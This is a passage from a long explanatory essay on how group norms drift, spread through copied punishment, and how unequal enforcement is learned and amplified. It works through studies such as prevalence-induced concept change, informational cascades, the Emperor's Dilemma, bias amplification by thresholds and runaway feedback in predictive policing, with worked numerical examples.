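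In this example the classifier would still return 0.95 for the rare free-rider, so it hasn't forgotten anything. Researchers could therefore tell the two explanations apart by showing the classifier the same test images throughout training. Rising predictions for cooperators would support the first explanation, and falling predictions for free-riders would support the second. Both could happen in the same run.

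### Standards that widen as violations become rare

As violations of a norm become rare, the people who enforce it may still find things to punish, because they may start to see violations in acts they used to accept. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested this first with colours. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6%. The first group judged the same dots alike at the beginning and the end, but the second group ended up calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

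The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when the drop was sudden. In another version, some students were told to judge consistently and others were offered a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The bonus reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it, while the instruction alone was associated with a larger shift. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the intermediate dots blue. A further study with 48 students found that the category of threatening faces also widened as those faces became rarer.

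In the final study, which is the most relevant to norms, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones.

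If a real board behaved like this, researchers watching its decisions would learn a stricter rule than their predecessors did, and they would be right about what the board now rejects. Nobody on the board would have decided to make the rule stricter. The experiment covers only the first half of this process, because nobody learned from the students' decisions. The students also applied their own standards rather than working out anyone else's.

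One explanation is that people judge things partly by their rank among what they have seen recently. A dot in the middle of the range is bluer than half the others when blue and purple dots are equally common, but bluer than 94% of them when blue dots are rare. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) describes a follow-up by Levari that supports this account. When the rarer category also came to include more extreme examples, so that the ambiguous ones kept their rank, the shift shrank or disappeared.

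Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues had 51 people judge coloured dots online, both with and without being told after each answer whether it was correct. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they are answering "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes come from wrongly answering "blue". In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, the category widened only for people who had not already done the task with feedback.

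Feedback might therefore not keep a norm stable. It could stop enforcers from punishing increasingly mild acts but make them overlook real violations. In earlier research on simulated baggage screening, people missed many more weapons when only 2% of bags contained one than when half did. Feedback also requires somebody who knows the right answer. The experimenters could define which dots were blue, but a group whose standards are shifting may have nobody who knows which acts are violations.

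Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a small neural network with a short-term memory would widen a category as its members became rare, as people do. The network narrowed the category instead. On a test set where that category was rare, it recognised only 61% of the rare items but nearly all the common ones. They conclude that simple sequential learning isn't enough to produce the human effect. However, the network was given the correct label for every training example, so its result resembles that of the people who received feedback. A software observer trained on labelled violations might likewise become too lenient as violations grow rare.

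Attempts to replicate the widening have had mixed results. Lyu and colleagues found it in their condition without feedback, and *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports it in two more experiments, which used colours. In *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a 2026 call for replications from the open-science organisation FORRT, a researcher reports reproducing the first study's results but says a student's online attempt failed. The call gives no details of that attempt, so it is hard to judge how much the failure matters.

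Clearer Thinking, an organisation that replicates psychology studies, repeated an experiment in which women had become more likely to judge ambiguous bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. The replication had 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original, and found an effect in the same direction that was not statistically significant. The test was weak because participants in the key condition saw very few ambiguous bodies. The evidence for colours is fairly good overall. None of these replications repeated the ethics study, so the case for widening moral standards depends much more heavily on 84 students at one university.

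### Passing a norm along a chain of learners

A norm can also drift without anyone changing their standards, because each newcomer learns it from imperfect evidence. Griffiths and Kalish studied this in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). In their model, learners form a chain and all start with the same prior. Each learner sees behaviour produced by the previous one, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, and draws a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability (its probability after the evidence), rather than adopting the most probable one. The learner then produces behaviour for the next. Griffiths and Kalish proved that in the long run the chance of finding a given hypothesis in the chain equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

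A small example shows how this works for norms. Suppose a group could have one of two rules. Newcomers start out 80% confident in the first and 20% in the second, perhaps because the first resembles rules they already know. Each newcomer sees one signal from the previous member, such as a rebuke, and it indicates that member's rule correctly 90% of the time. After a signal for the first rule, its probability is

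(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97.

After a signal for the second rule, the first still has a probability of 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. So a newcomer adopts the first rule about 91% of the time when learning from someone who holds it, and about 37% of the time when learning from someone who holds the second. The table gives the chance that a member holds the first rule.

| Learners since the start | Chain began with the first rule | Chain began with the second rule |
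|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 91% | 37% |
| 2 | 86% | 57% |
| 3 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 77% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |

An example with 100 separate chains shows why the figure settles at 80%. If 80 current members hold the first rule and 20 hold the second, they send, on average, 74 signals for the first rule and 26 for the second. Of the 74 newcomers who see a signal for the first rule, 72 adopt it, and so do 8 of the other 26, which makes 80 again. Individual chains keep switching between the rules, but the overall proportion stays the same.

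Better evidence slows the drift without changing where it ends. A chain that began with the second rule comes within one percentage point of 80% after seven learners if each newcomer sees one signal, and after 31 learners if each sees three independent signals. A group that existed for only ten generations might therefore keep most of its original norm if newcomers saw enough rebukes, while a group with little visible enforcement would end up with whatever newcomers expected.

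The outcome also depends on learners drawing their rule at random. If they always adopted the more probable rule, they would follow the signal in this example, and the chain would hold each rule half the time. If the signals were also right only 75% of the time, the first rule would still be 57% probable after a signal for the second. Every newcomer would then adopt the first rule, and the second would disappear after one generation.

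### Norms that outlast the agents who hold them

Real newcomers usually have more than one person to learn from. Oldenburg and Tan tested whether norms survive in a group of six agents whose members die and are replaced one by one. The agents had three roles, with an older and a younger agent in each. When an agent died, a "child" took over its role and started with a probability of only 5% for each candidate norm. Three experienced agents supplied the original norms, and each run covered three generational cycles. The agents repeatedly drew norms at random according to their beliefs, followed them for ten steps, and never punished each other.

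Prohibitions passed easily from one generation to the next. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But the group forgot obligations such as cleaning the river even when agents lived for 600 steps, although a newcomer in the earlier experiment had learned most of the norms, including cleaning duties, within 300.

Oldenburg and Tan suggest two reasons. First, the ban applied to everyone, so a young agent could learn it from five others, while a duty applied to a single role, so a young cleaner could learn it only from the older cleaner. Second, the random draws disrupted long tasks. An agent on its way to clean the river would give up if its next draw left out the duty, and the agents watching it then had less evidence that the duty existed.

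These results fit the chain model fairly well. Newcomers thought each norm improbable, so a chain of random-drawing learners should gradually lose it, and lose it faster when evidence is scarce. The prohibitions survived, but three generational cycles may be too few to reveal a slow decline. Unlike the learners in the chain model, the agents also assume that everyone else already knows the norms. An agent may therefore mistake another's tentative compliance for evidence from someone who knows, which could keep a norm going.

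The same assumption lets new norms emerge. In another experiment, three learners began with no established norms. When one of them happened to draw a norm and follow it for ten steps, the others became slightly more confident that the norm existed, and so more likely to follow it. For the norms that eventually caught on, the learners' average belief rose gradually. The geometric mean of their beliefs, which stays low as long as even one learner is doubtful, then rose sharply as all three came to agree.

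Many of these norms had no useful function. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to the agents' built-in aversion to breaking norms, which leads them to keep obeying a rule whether or not it helps them. A norm's stability therefore doesn't show that it is useful or that anyone chose it. As in the Classifier Norm Model, a mistaken belief in a rule became correct once the other agents shared it, although without sanctions the rule would not yet be a norm in the full sense.

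### Telling drift from a norm that has changed

When a group drops or replaces a norm, a good learner's beliefs should change too, so a change in beliefs isn't always drift. Stopping a classifier's training prevents it from forgetting, but also from learning that the group now punishes something else.

The agents in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* delete a norm if they recheck it and find no evidence of sanctions. In one experiment, 50 agents moved among four simulated parks. Two agents punished littering and two punished eating. In one park, the last punisher left at about iteration 463, and by iteration 560 no agent there held either norm. Some agents had rechecked the norms and deleted them. Others had left, and the agents who replaced them had arrived without any norms. When an agent that punished eating came to the park at iteration 944, some of the others began to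 infer the norm against eating again.

These agents were right to drop the norms, because nobody in the park was enforcing them any more. But they would also have dropped them if everyone had been obeying, and might then have had to relearn them by breaking them. Relearning this way is acceptable for a norm against littering, but poor for one where a single violation could seriously hurt someone.

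An agent could often avoid the mistake by counting unpunished violations rather than just looking for recent sanctions. Each unpunished violation multiplies the odds that the norm is still in force by one minus the enforcement rate. In the park experiment, punishers responded to 25% of littering but only 5% of eating. At those rates, it would take about 10 unpunished cases of littering to divide the odds by 20, but about 58 unpunished cases of eating. An agent that applied the same waiting period to both would give up the norm against eating too soon or keep the norm against littering too long.

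The agents look for norms every five iterations at first, and lengthen the interval by five whenever they find nothing new. Finding a new norm or moving to another park resets the interval. This saves computation, but an agent checks least often when its norms have been stable for a long time, so it may be slow to notice that one has ended.

Memory helps agents that return to a park. When agents remembered the norms of parks they had left, an average of 77% of the agents in a park held its norm, compared with 47% when they started afresh each time. Agents with memory still asked another agent whether a remembered norm was in force before adopting it again. The advantage depends on the punishers staying where they are, because a remembered norm may no longer apply if they move.

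## How copied punishment turns into a cascade

Norms often drift slowly, but a group can gain a new rule within days when people copy each other's punishments. Suppose the nurse in the care home rebukes a colleague for changing the channel. A porter who sees this has no firm opinion about the television, but assumes the nurse knows what upsets the residents. The next day the porter sees someone else change the channel and objects as well. A cook who has heard both objections is surer than the porter was that changing the channel is wrong, and objects the next time someone does it.

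People can conclude for several reasons that they should punish what others punish. The porter thinks the nurse is better informed. The cook may also worry that colleagues will think less of someone who lets the act pass, or may want their approval. Whatever the reason, the three rebukes an onlooker hears are not independent opinions.

### How two people can decide for everyone

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models what happens when people decide in turn whether to adopt a behaviour and copy each other because they think others may know better. In this section, the behaviour is punishing a particular act.

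An act is either a violation or harmless, and at first both are equally likely. Members of a group come across it one after another, and each either punishes it or lets it pass. Each has a private judgement that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier members did but not what they thought. Members consider punishing a harmless act as bad as letting a violation pass. A member who finds the two possibilities equally likely tosses a coin.

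A private judgement that the act is a violation has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and the opposite judgement has a ratio of 3/7. The first member has nothing else to go on and follows this judgement, so the second can tell what it was. If the second member agrees, they do the same. If they disagree, the two ratios cancel out and the second member tosses a coin. This gives the following probabilities:

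| First two members | If the act is a violation | If the act is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both punish | 59.5% | 19.5% |
| One punishes, one lets it pass | 21% | 21% |
| Both let it pass | 19.5% | 59.5% |

After two punishments, the odds that the act is a violation are 59.5 to 19.5, or about 3 to 1. A third member who privately thinks the act is harmless multiplies these odds by 3/7, which gives about 1.3 to 1, and so still punishes. The fourth member knows that the third would have punished in any case, so the fourth learns nothing from that punishment and faces the same odds of 3 to 1. The same is true of every later member, so they all punish.

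By the same reasoning, everybody lets the act pass if the first two members do. If the first two respond differently, their responses cancel out and the third member is in the same position as the first. About 4% of groups are still undecided after four members. Of the groups that settle, 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%, settle on the wrong answer, and everyone in them ends up punishing a harmless act or ignoring a real violation.

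The table below compares cascades with a single person's judgement and with a majority vote among eleven people who judge independently.

| Accuracy of each private judgement | One person is wrong | Cascade is wrong | Majority of eleven is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

A cascade is only slightly more reliable than one person, however many people join it, because it uses so few of their judgements. A respected first punisher can make a cascade less reliable. If the first member is right 71% of the time and the rest 70%, the second member defers to the first, and so does everyone else, so they are all wrong together 29% of the time. They also copy any tendency the first punisher has to single out members of one group.

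Real groups may be less prone to such cascades. In laboratory versions of the game, people trust their own judgement more than the model assumes, and many cascades break. But the model also assumes that members notice when someone lets an act pass. In a common room, people notice a rebuke much more readily than a colleague's silence, and an observer who overlooks the silences sees only the evidence in favour of punishing.

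### Counting copies as independent evidence

Suppose an onlooker sees the first five members punish the act and treats the punishments as five independent judgements. The onlooker multiplies the odds of a violation by 7/3 for each punishment, which raises even odds to about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. The correct odds are still 3 to 1, or about 75%, because the last three members would have punished whatever they thought. After such a run, the onlooker expects to be wrong about one time in seventy, but the act is harmless about one time in four.

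The error grows with the number of copies. After ten punishments, the onlooker's odds are about 4,800 to 1, but the correct odds haven't changed. The Bayesian observer that Cranefield and colleagues built would reach even higher odds, because it multiplies the odds of a norm by about 98 for every punished violation and cannot represent copying.

To avoid the error, an onlooker needs to know which punishers had seen others punish. Five rebukes from people on different shifts who have never discussed the television are much stronger evidence of a norm than five from people in the same room. The onlooker also needs to know the order of the rebukes, because the first punisher had nobody to copy.

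A copied punishment is good evidence of what the group will punish next, as it was for the agents in the Classifier Norm Model, but it is weak evidence of whether the act is harmful or whether members privately object to it.

### Do people copy punishment?

*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* tested this with 314 adults in Quebec. Each read 17 descriptions of minor offences, such as someone swearing at their children's daycare, and chose whether to do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid them or confront them. Participants then saw how 22 other people had responded to different offences. In each of three conditions, 15 of the 22 had chosen the same kind of punishment and three had done nothing. Finally, participants judged the original 17 offences again.

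Participants shifted only slightly towards the punishment they had seen most. Among those who had mostly seen gossip, the estimated probability of choosing gossip rose by 3.4 percentage points, from 2.6% to 6.0%, compared with about one point in each of the other two conditions. The same measure rose by 1.4 points for avoidance and 0.6 points for confrontation, and each of these increases was clearly larger than in only one of the other two conditions. Doing nothing remained by far the most common choice.

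Participants' ratings of how inappropriate the offences were did not change overall. So people can start to punish an act more without thinking worse of it, and an onlooker who takes their punishments as new moral judgements will be misled. But when participants switched from ignoring an offence to punishing it, they also rated it about a quarter of a point worse on a seven-point scale. The study had no group that saw mostly inaction, so some of the general increase in punishment may have come from answering the same questions twice, and the differences between conditions are better evidence of copying than that increase is.

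People may also learn to punish even when it costs them money. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences* used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so it punishes the proposer at the responder's expense. Responders often reject offers that give them too little but rarely reject those that give them too much.

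In each of two experiments, 200 Americans accepted or rejected offers to split money, first for themselves and then on behalf of a "Teacher", who told them after each choice what the Teacher would have preferred. One Teacher rejected only offers that gave the Teacher too little, while the other also rejected offers that gave the Teacher too much. Participants then played for themselves again. In the first experiment, the rejection rate for offers that gave participants 90% of the money rose by about 15 percentage points more with the second Teacher than with the first. In the second experiment, the difference was still 12 points, even though participants had received no feedback on those offers. They had apparently inferred a general dislike of inequality rather than memorised which offers to reject.

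Unlike the Quebec participants, these participants also came to rate the generous offers as less fair. The Teacher had shown them fairness ratings as well as choices, which may explain the difference. The journal eLife judged the evidence incomplete, mainly because participants may not have learned to value equality from the second Teacher; seeing the first Teacher behave more selfishly may instead have reduced their guilt about accepting generous offers. The researchers acknowledge that a comparison with an indifferent Teacher, or with no feedback, would help settle this.

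Approval gives people another reason to join in. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, using a classifier to find expressions of moral outrage, which typically blame someone or call for punishment. When a user's outrage received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day.

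In two experiments with 120 people each, participants scrolled through a feed and then chose posts to share. After a feed in which three-quarters of the posts expressed outrage, the odds that they first chose an outraged post were about 5 to 1. After a neutral feed, the odds that they first chose a neutral post were less than 2 to 1. However, the experimenters had told participants to learn what their new network liked and rewarded them for getting likes. The outraged posts in the feed also displayed more likes. The experiments therefore show how quickly people learn which expressions a group rewards, but not whether they feel the outrage they express.

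In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they posted, and found that observers saw more outrage in the posts than the users reported. An onlooker who counts copied condemnations as independent may therefore also overestimate how strongly each person feels. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests that a few strong condemners could in this way draw in others until the punishment becomes excessive, but leaves the question of when this happens to future experiments.

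The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Wynn and colleagues don't show whether language models copy punishment, because the newcomers in them received sanctions but never punished anyone. The agents that Jha and colleagues tested did copy each other's choices and then explored less, and cascades are unreliable because they lose information in this way. Language-model agents could also mislead an onlooker without copying. If five agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes, their five punishments may give the onlooker little more evidence than one would.

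### A rule that almost nobody believes in

In the cascades that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, people punish an act because they think it is probably wrong. But people may also enforce a rule they privately oppose. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) mentions a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives where members enforced dietary rules in public, broke them in private, and overestimated how much the others supported the rules. Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance.

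Centola and colleagues suggest that people who conform under pressure worry about looking insincere, and that criticising others is a cheap way to look like a true believer. They simulated 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Five agents believed in a norm and always obeyed it. They also enforced it whenever enough of their neighbours broke it. The other 995 opposed the norm, with a strength of conviction *S* between 0 and 0.38. Let *P* be the share of an agent's neighbours who enforce the norm minus the share who enforce the opposite. An opponent then

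- obeys the norm if *P* > *S*
- also enforces it if *P* > *S* + *K*

where *K* is the extra cost of enforcement. The researchers set *K* at 0.125, so an agent needs pressure from one more neighbour to enforce the norm than to obey it.

At first everyone acted on their own beliefs and nobody enforced anything. When the five believers were neighbours, they set off a cascade that made nearly everyone obey. An opponent next to three of them faces a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375, and starts to enforce the norm if *S* is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of opponents. These new enforcers put pressure on their own neighbours, and the norm spreads outwards. The believers have no reason to keep enforcing once all their neighbours obey. In a typical run, everyone except the believers ended up enforcing the norm, so an onlooker who took enforcement as a sign of belief would have been wrong about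 every agent.

The cascade depended on who could see whom. When the researchers scattered the believers, each opponent usually had at most one as a neighbour. One neighbour in eight exerts a pressure of exactly 0.125, which is never enough to make an opponent enforce the norm. When every agent could see every other, the five believers made up only about 0.5% of the agents anyone saw, and again no cascade started. Random ties between distant agents weakened the cascade once they made up about 1% of all ties, and prevented it above 10%. Centola and colleagues explain that local samples mislead agents about how popular the norm is, and that distant ties make those samples more representative.

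Real neighbourhoods may work differently because people can confide in each other, which agents in the simulation cannot do. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that members of the vegetarian cooperatives judged support for the rules more accurately where friendships were tightly clustered, because people admitted their own violations to close friends.

The researchers also let opponents gradually come to believe in the norm they were enforcing. This caused enforcement to collapse, and in the run they describe, two-thirds of the agents eventually stopped obeying. Converts stopped enforcing because they no longer had any insincerity to hide and believed too weakly to enforce the norm for its own sake. The remaining opponents then faced less pressure. This result depends heavily on the assumed motives, and real converts are sometimes the keenest enforcers.

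### Criticising the dissenter in public

*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) tested whether people enforce opinions they doubt. In the experiment, 52 students tasted three wines. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and wine C had vinegar in it. Before giving their own ratings, students saw ratings from four computer-simulated tasters. All four praised A and rated B far lower, and most rated it below even the vinegary C. A fifth simulated taster then dissented by giving A and B the same high rating.

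Next, the students graded each other's tasting ability. Those who had agreed with the majority that B was worse than A gave the dissenter lower grades than they gave the others if they expected everyone to see the grades, but higher grades if the grades were private. Students who had not gone along with the majority favoured the dissenter either way.

In a second experiment, 76 students graded a passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The researchers attributed it to a distinguished Harvard professor. On a scale where an A counts as 4, the students gave it an average of 1.56 in private but 2.73 after seeing four others praise it. Students who had praised it themselves again graded the lone critic lower than the others in public, but about the same in private.

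The difference between public and private grades is good evidence that some criticism is for show, but the reason for it is less clear. Students may have wanted to prove their sincerity, as Willer and colleagues argue, or to please the four people they had agreed with. Some students the researchers counted as conforming may also have really preferred wine A, since 11 students rated B above A in spite of the majority. A bad grade for wine tasting is a mild sanction, so the experiments don't show that people would inflict serious harm to keep up appearances.

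Mild pressure may be enough to make people enforce a judgement they are unsure about, but not one they can plainly taste is false. In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it, and the students didn't go along with them.

In a third study, Willer and colleagues found that people assume someone who enforces a norm genuinely supports it. People who don't support the norm can therefore hide this by enforcing it, which leads the next onlooker to overestimate support for the norm.

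### Why punishment can preserve almost any rule

Once most people enforce a rule, it can last even if it helps nobody. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, even one that disadvantages those who do it, if people also punish those who fail to punish.

A simplified version shows why. Let *k* be the cost of obeying a rule, *c* the cost of punishing, and *L* the loss from being punished. Suppose that everyone obeys, and that everyone punishes both rule-breakers and people who let them off. Someone who breaks the rule saves *k* and loses *L*. Someone who obeys but refuses to punish saves *c* and loses *L*. Nobody gains by acting differently as long as

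*L* > *k* and *L* > *c*.

Neither condition depends on what the rule does for the group. The rule could prevent theft, require dark feathers on arrows, or keep everyone planting blue berries that nobody prefers.

The result explains why a bad rule can persist but not how it becomes common, a distinction Centola and colleagues also make. In their simulation, universal enforcement is stable even when every agent sees every other and there are no believers, because no agent will deviate alone. Five believers can't bring such a population to that point from a state in which nobody enforces the norm, but a local cascade can.

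### What stops a cascade

When people punish only because they think others know better, one person's public dissent can end the copying. Suppose a thousand people have rebuked colleagues over the television, all but the first two by copying, so the rebukes reflect only about two people's judgements. A resident then says publicly that the channel doesn't matter, and the staff consider this slightly less reliable than their own judgement, say right 69% of the time. The odds of a violation fall from about 3 to 1 to 1.4 to 1. Staff who privately think the act is harmless now put the odds at 0.6 to 1 and stop objecting, so everyone's behaviour again reveals what they think.

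Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a well-informed person who decides late can break a cascade in the same way. A group may therefore make better decisions if its least experienced members respond first, although the researchers doubt that this order would arise by itself.

Dissent works less well when people punish under pressure. When Centola and colleagues added as many stubborn opponents of the norm as there were believers, the cascades spread just as before. In the wine and text experiments, dissenters lost public support from people who shared their doubts. Privacy may help more than open dissent in such cases. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people stopped agreeing with a majority that was obviously wrong when they could answer anonymously.

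Making punishment take more effort also slows cascades, but it protects real offenders too. Suppose punishing takes just enough effort that undecided members let the act pass instead of tossing a coin. In the model with 70% accuracy, the share of harmless acts that everyone ends up punishing then falls from 25% to 11%, while the share of real violations that everyone ends up ignoring rises from 25% to 38%. In the simulation of unpopular norms, a *K* of 0.375 would stop three enforcing neighbours from persuading any opponent to join in.

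Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe a related limit. Everyone benefits when somebody punishes a person who won't cooperate, but only the punisher bears the burden. People who cooperate but leave the punishing to others therefore do better than those who punish, unless others punish them for not punishing.

The risk of retaliation may change the form of a cascade rather than end it. Someone who confronts an offender risks an angry reply, while gossip and avoidance are safer. In the Quebec experiment, gossip spread most and confrontation least, but gossip was also more popular than confrontation to begin with, so the risk of retaliation may not explain the difference. If people do switch to gossip to protect themselves, the offender loses the chance to answer back, and onlookers find it harder to tell who is repeating whom.

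## How unequal enforcement is learned and amplified

Someone who copies a punishment also copies the punisher's choice of whom to punish. If a group punishes some members more readily than others for the same act, an observer may learn the inequality along with the rule, or wrongly conclude that the members punished more often behave worse.

### Eighty rebukes and twenty

Suppose the care home has a rule that staff must not change the channel during a programme. Over a year, agency staff break it 100 times and permanent staff break it 100 times. The nurses rebuke agency staff 80 times and permanent staff 20 times. An onlooker who hears only the rebukes could draw three conclusions:

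- Agency staff offend more. If nurses rebuke both groups equally readily, agency staff must break the rule four times as often.
- Each group has its own rule. Perhaps permanent staff may change the channel, and their 20 rebukes were strays.
- The same rule binds everyone, and the nurses enforce it unequally.

The third explanation is true here, but the rebukes are consistent with all of them. Which one the onlooker believes will probably depend on their earlier opinions, as it did for the villagers who disagreed about daxing. More data could distinguish the explanations, because their predictions differ.

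| Explanation | Channel changes by each group | Share of permanent staff's channel changes that draw a rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff offend more | Four times as many by agency staff | Same as for agency staff |
| The rule binds only agency staff | Any numbers | Same as for harmless acts |
| Nurses enforce one rule unequally | Equal numbers | Lower than for agency staff, higher than for harmless acts |

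The onlooker first needs a count of channel changes that is independent of the nurses, such as the television's own log checked against the staff rota. Equal counts rule out the first explanation. The onlooker then needs to know how often nurses rebuke permanent staff who have done nothing wrong. If one harmless act in a hundred draws a rebuke, 20 rebukes for 100 channel changes are far too many to be mistakes, so the rule must bind permanent staff too. If one harmless act in five draws a rebuke, the onlooker should expect 20 rebukes even with no rule at all.

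Enforcement can be unequal without ill will. Nurses may notice more violations by agency staff because the nurses' desk faces the room where agency staff work. Comparing only the violations that a nurse clearly saw would show whether nurses also excuse permanent staff more readily.

Cranefield and colleagues' Bayesian observer would reach the second conclusion if it considered a separate rule for each group. It assumes that people punish nearly every violation, so permanent staff's 80 unpunished violations would easily outweigh their 20 punished ones, and it would become almost certain that no rule binds them. An observer that ignored the groups would see 100 punished and 100 unpunished violations and correctly conclude that the rule binds everyone. An observer that estimated a separate enforcement rate for each group would also reach the correct conclusion, provided it were given the rate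 of stray rebukes.

### How a threshold turns 80 to 20 into 100 to 0

Now suppose that a learner correctly predicts that the nurses will object to 80% of agency staff's channel changes and 20% of permanent staff's, and itself objects whenever its prediction exceeds one half. It will rebuke agency staff every time and permanent staff never. (Agents in the Classifier Norm Model earn their reward for punishing by a threshold of this kind.)

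*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which concerns the automated scoring of work by students who are still learning English, measures bias amplification as

amplification = gap between groups in the model's output − gap in the data.

The learner's gap is 100 percentage points and the nurses' gap is 60, so the amplification is 40 points.

A much smaller gap can grow just as large. In an example from *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024), a company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones. It trains a program on these records and then hires anyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least one half, which means every man and no woman. The company's old decisions account for 2 points of the new gap, and the threshold adds the other 98. *Mind the Gap* also points out that a threshold can shrink a gap. If the nurses rebuked 95% of one group's violations and 60% of the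 other's, the learner would rebuke both groups every time. When the learner knows only group membership, the gap grows only if the threshold lies between the two rates.

The threshold is tempting because it predicts individual cases most accurately, matching the nurses' responses 80% of the time. If the learner instead rebuked agency staff at random 80% of the time and permanent staff 20% of the time, it would reproduce the nurses' gap but match their responses in only 68% of cases. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, found the same trade-off in commercial software that guesses voters' race from details such as name and address. In North Carolina, the software labelled 28.2% fewer voters as African American than had described themselves that way. Poorly calibrated probabilities caused 16.3 points of this shortfall, and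 choosing the most likely label for each voter caused the other 11.9. Dong and colleagues prove that this second error remains even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, unless the model can identify everyone's group with certainty.

The next newcomer to the care home may learn the norms by watching the learner. This newcomer would see agency staff rebuked every time and permanent staff never, just as if the rule applied only to agency staff.

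A learner can be unfair without widening the gap, since the one that rebukes at random still reproduces the nurses' full 60-point gap. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) makes this point with COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its risk scores showed almost no amplification for two racial groups at nearly any threshold. Yet among people who did not go on to reoffend, the tool called one group high-risk far more often than the other.

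A new model trained on the same kind of data can still amplify the disparity. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that the COMPAS dataset had a disparate impact ratio of 0.48, where 1 would mean equal outcomes for both racial groups. A logistic regression, a simple predictive model, lowered the ratio to 0.37. This is compatible with the earlier result, which used a different measure and concerned COMPAS's own scores rather than a newly trained model.

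Amplification also depends on what a learner can easily see. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found in controlled experiments that amplification occurred mainly when a model could recognise someone's group more easily than the category it was supposed to predict. An observer across the common room may see an agency uniform clearly but barely see the remote, so the uniform becomes its best clue. Something similar may have happened in the berry game. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have first learned just to zap agents of a particular colour. Group size matters too. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that standard training can produce a model that has mostly learned the majority's traits, and that learning the minority's traits takes additional training.

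### When punishers look where they punished before

An unequal record can also affect where punishers look. If nurses watch agency staff more closely because of their 80 rebukes, they will catch more of their violations, and the longer record will seem to justify the extra scrutiny. Researchers have studied this loop mainly in predictive policing, where software uses crime records to direct patrols.

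*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models the feedback between patrols and recorded crime with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send their only patrol to the matching neighbourhood. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour. Crime in the other neighbourhood that day goes unrecorded, so it adds no ball.

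Suppose the urn starts with 80 red balls and 20 black ones, and both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime. The patrol goes to the red neighbourhood four times as often, so it finds four times as many crimes there. On average, the share of red balls stays at 80% however long this continues, so nobody could tell from the records that the neighbourhoods have equal crime. If the chance of finding a crime is 11% in one neighbourhood and 10% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the first, although a split proportionate to crime would be about 52 to 48.

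This can take a very long time. In a typical run that starts with 50 balls of each colour, the neighbourhood with slightly more crime would not reach a 90% share until the urn held more than a trillion balls. One neighbourhood comes to dominate the records much faster if the police always patrol the one with more records. With 80 records against 20, they would never visit the second neighbourhood.

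Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding more of the discoveries from neighbourhoods the police visit more often, or by giving those discoveries less weight. With 80 red balls and 20 black ones, a discovery in the red neighbourhood adds a ball 20% of the time, and one in the black neighbourhood 80% of the time. The red neighbourhood gets four times as many visits but each discovery there counts a quarter as much, so both colours grow at the same rate and the split moves towards 50 to 50.

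Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. Suppose one neighbourhood has twice as much crime as the other, and reported crimes count the same as those patrols discover. Without the correction, that neighbourhood ends up with about 73% of patrols instead of 67%, its share of the crime.

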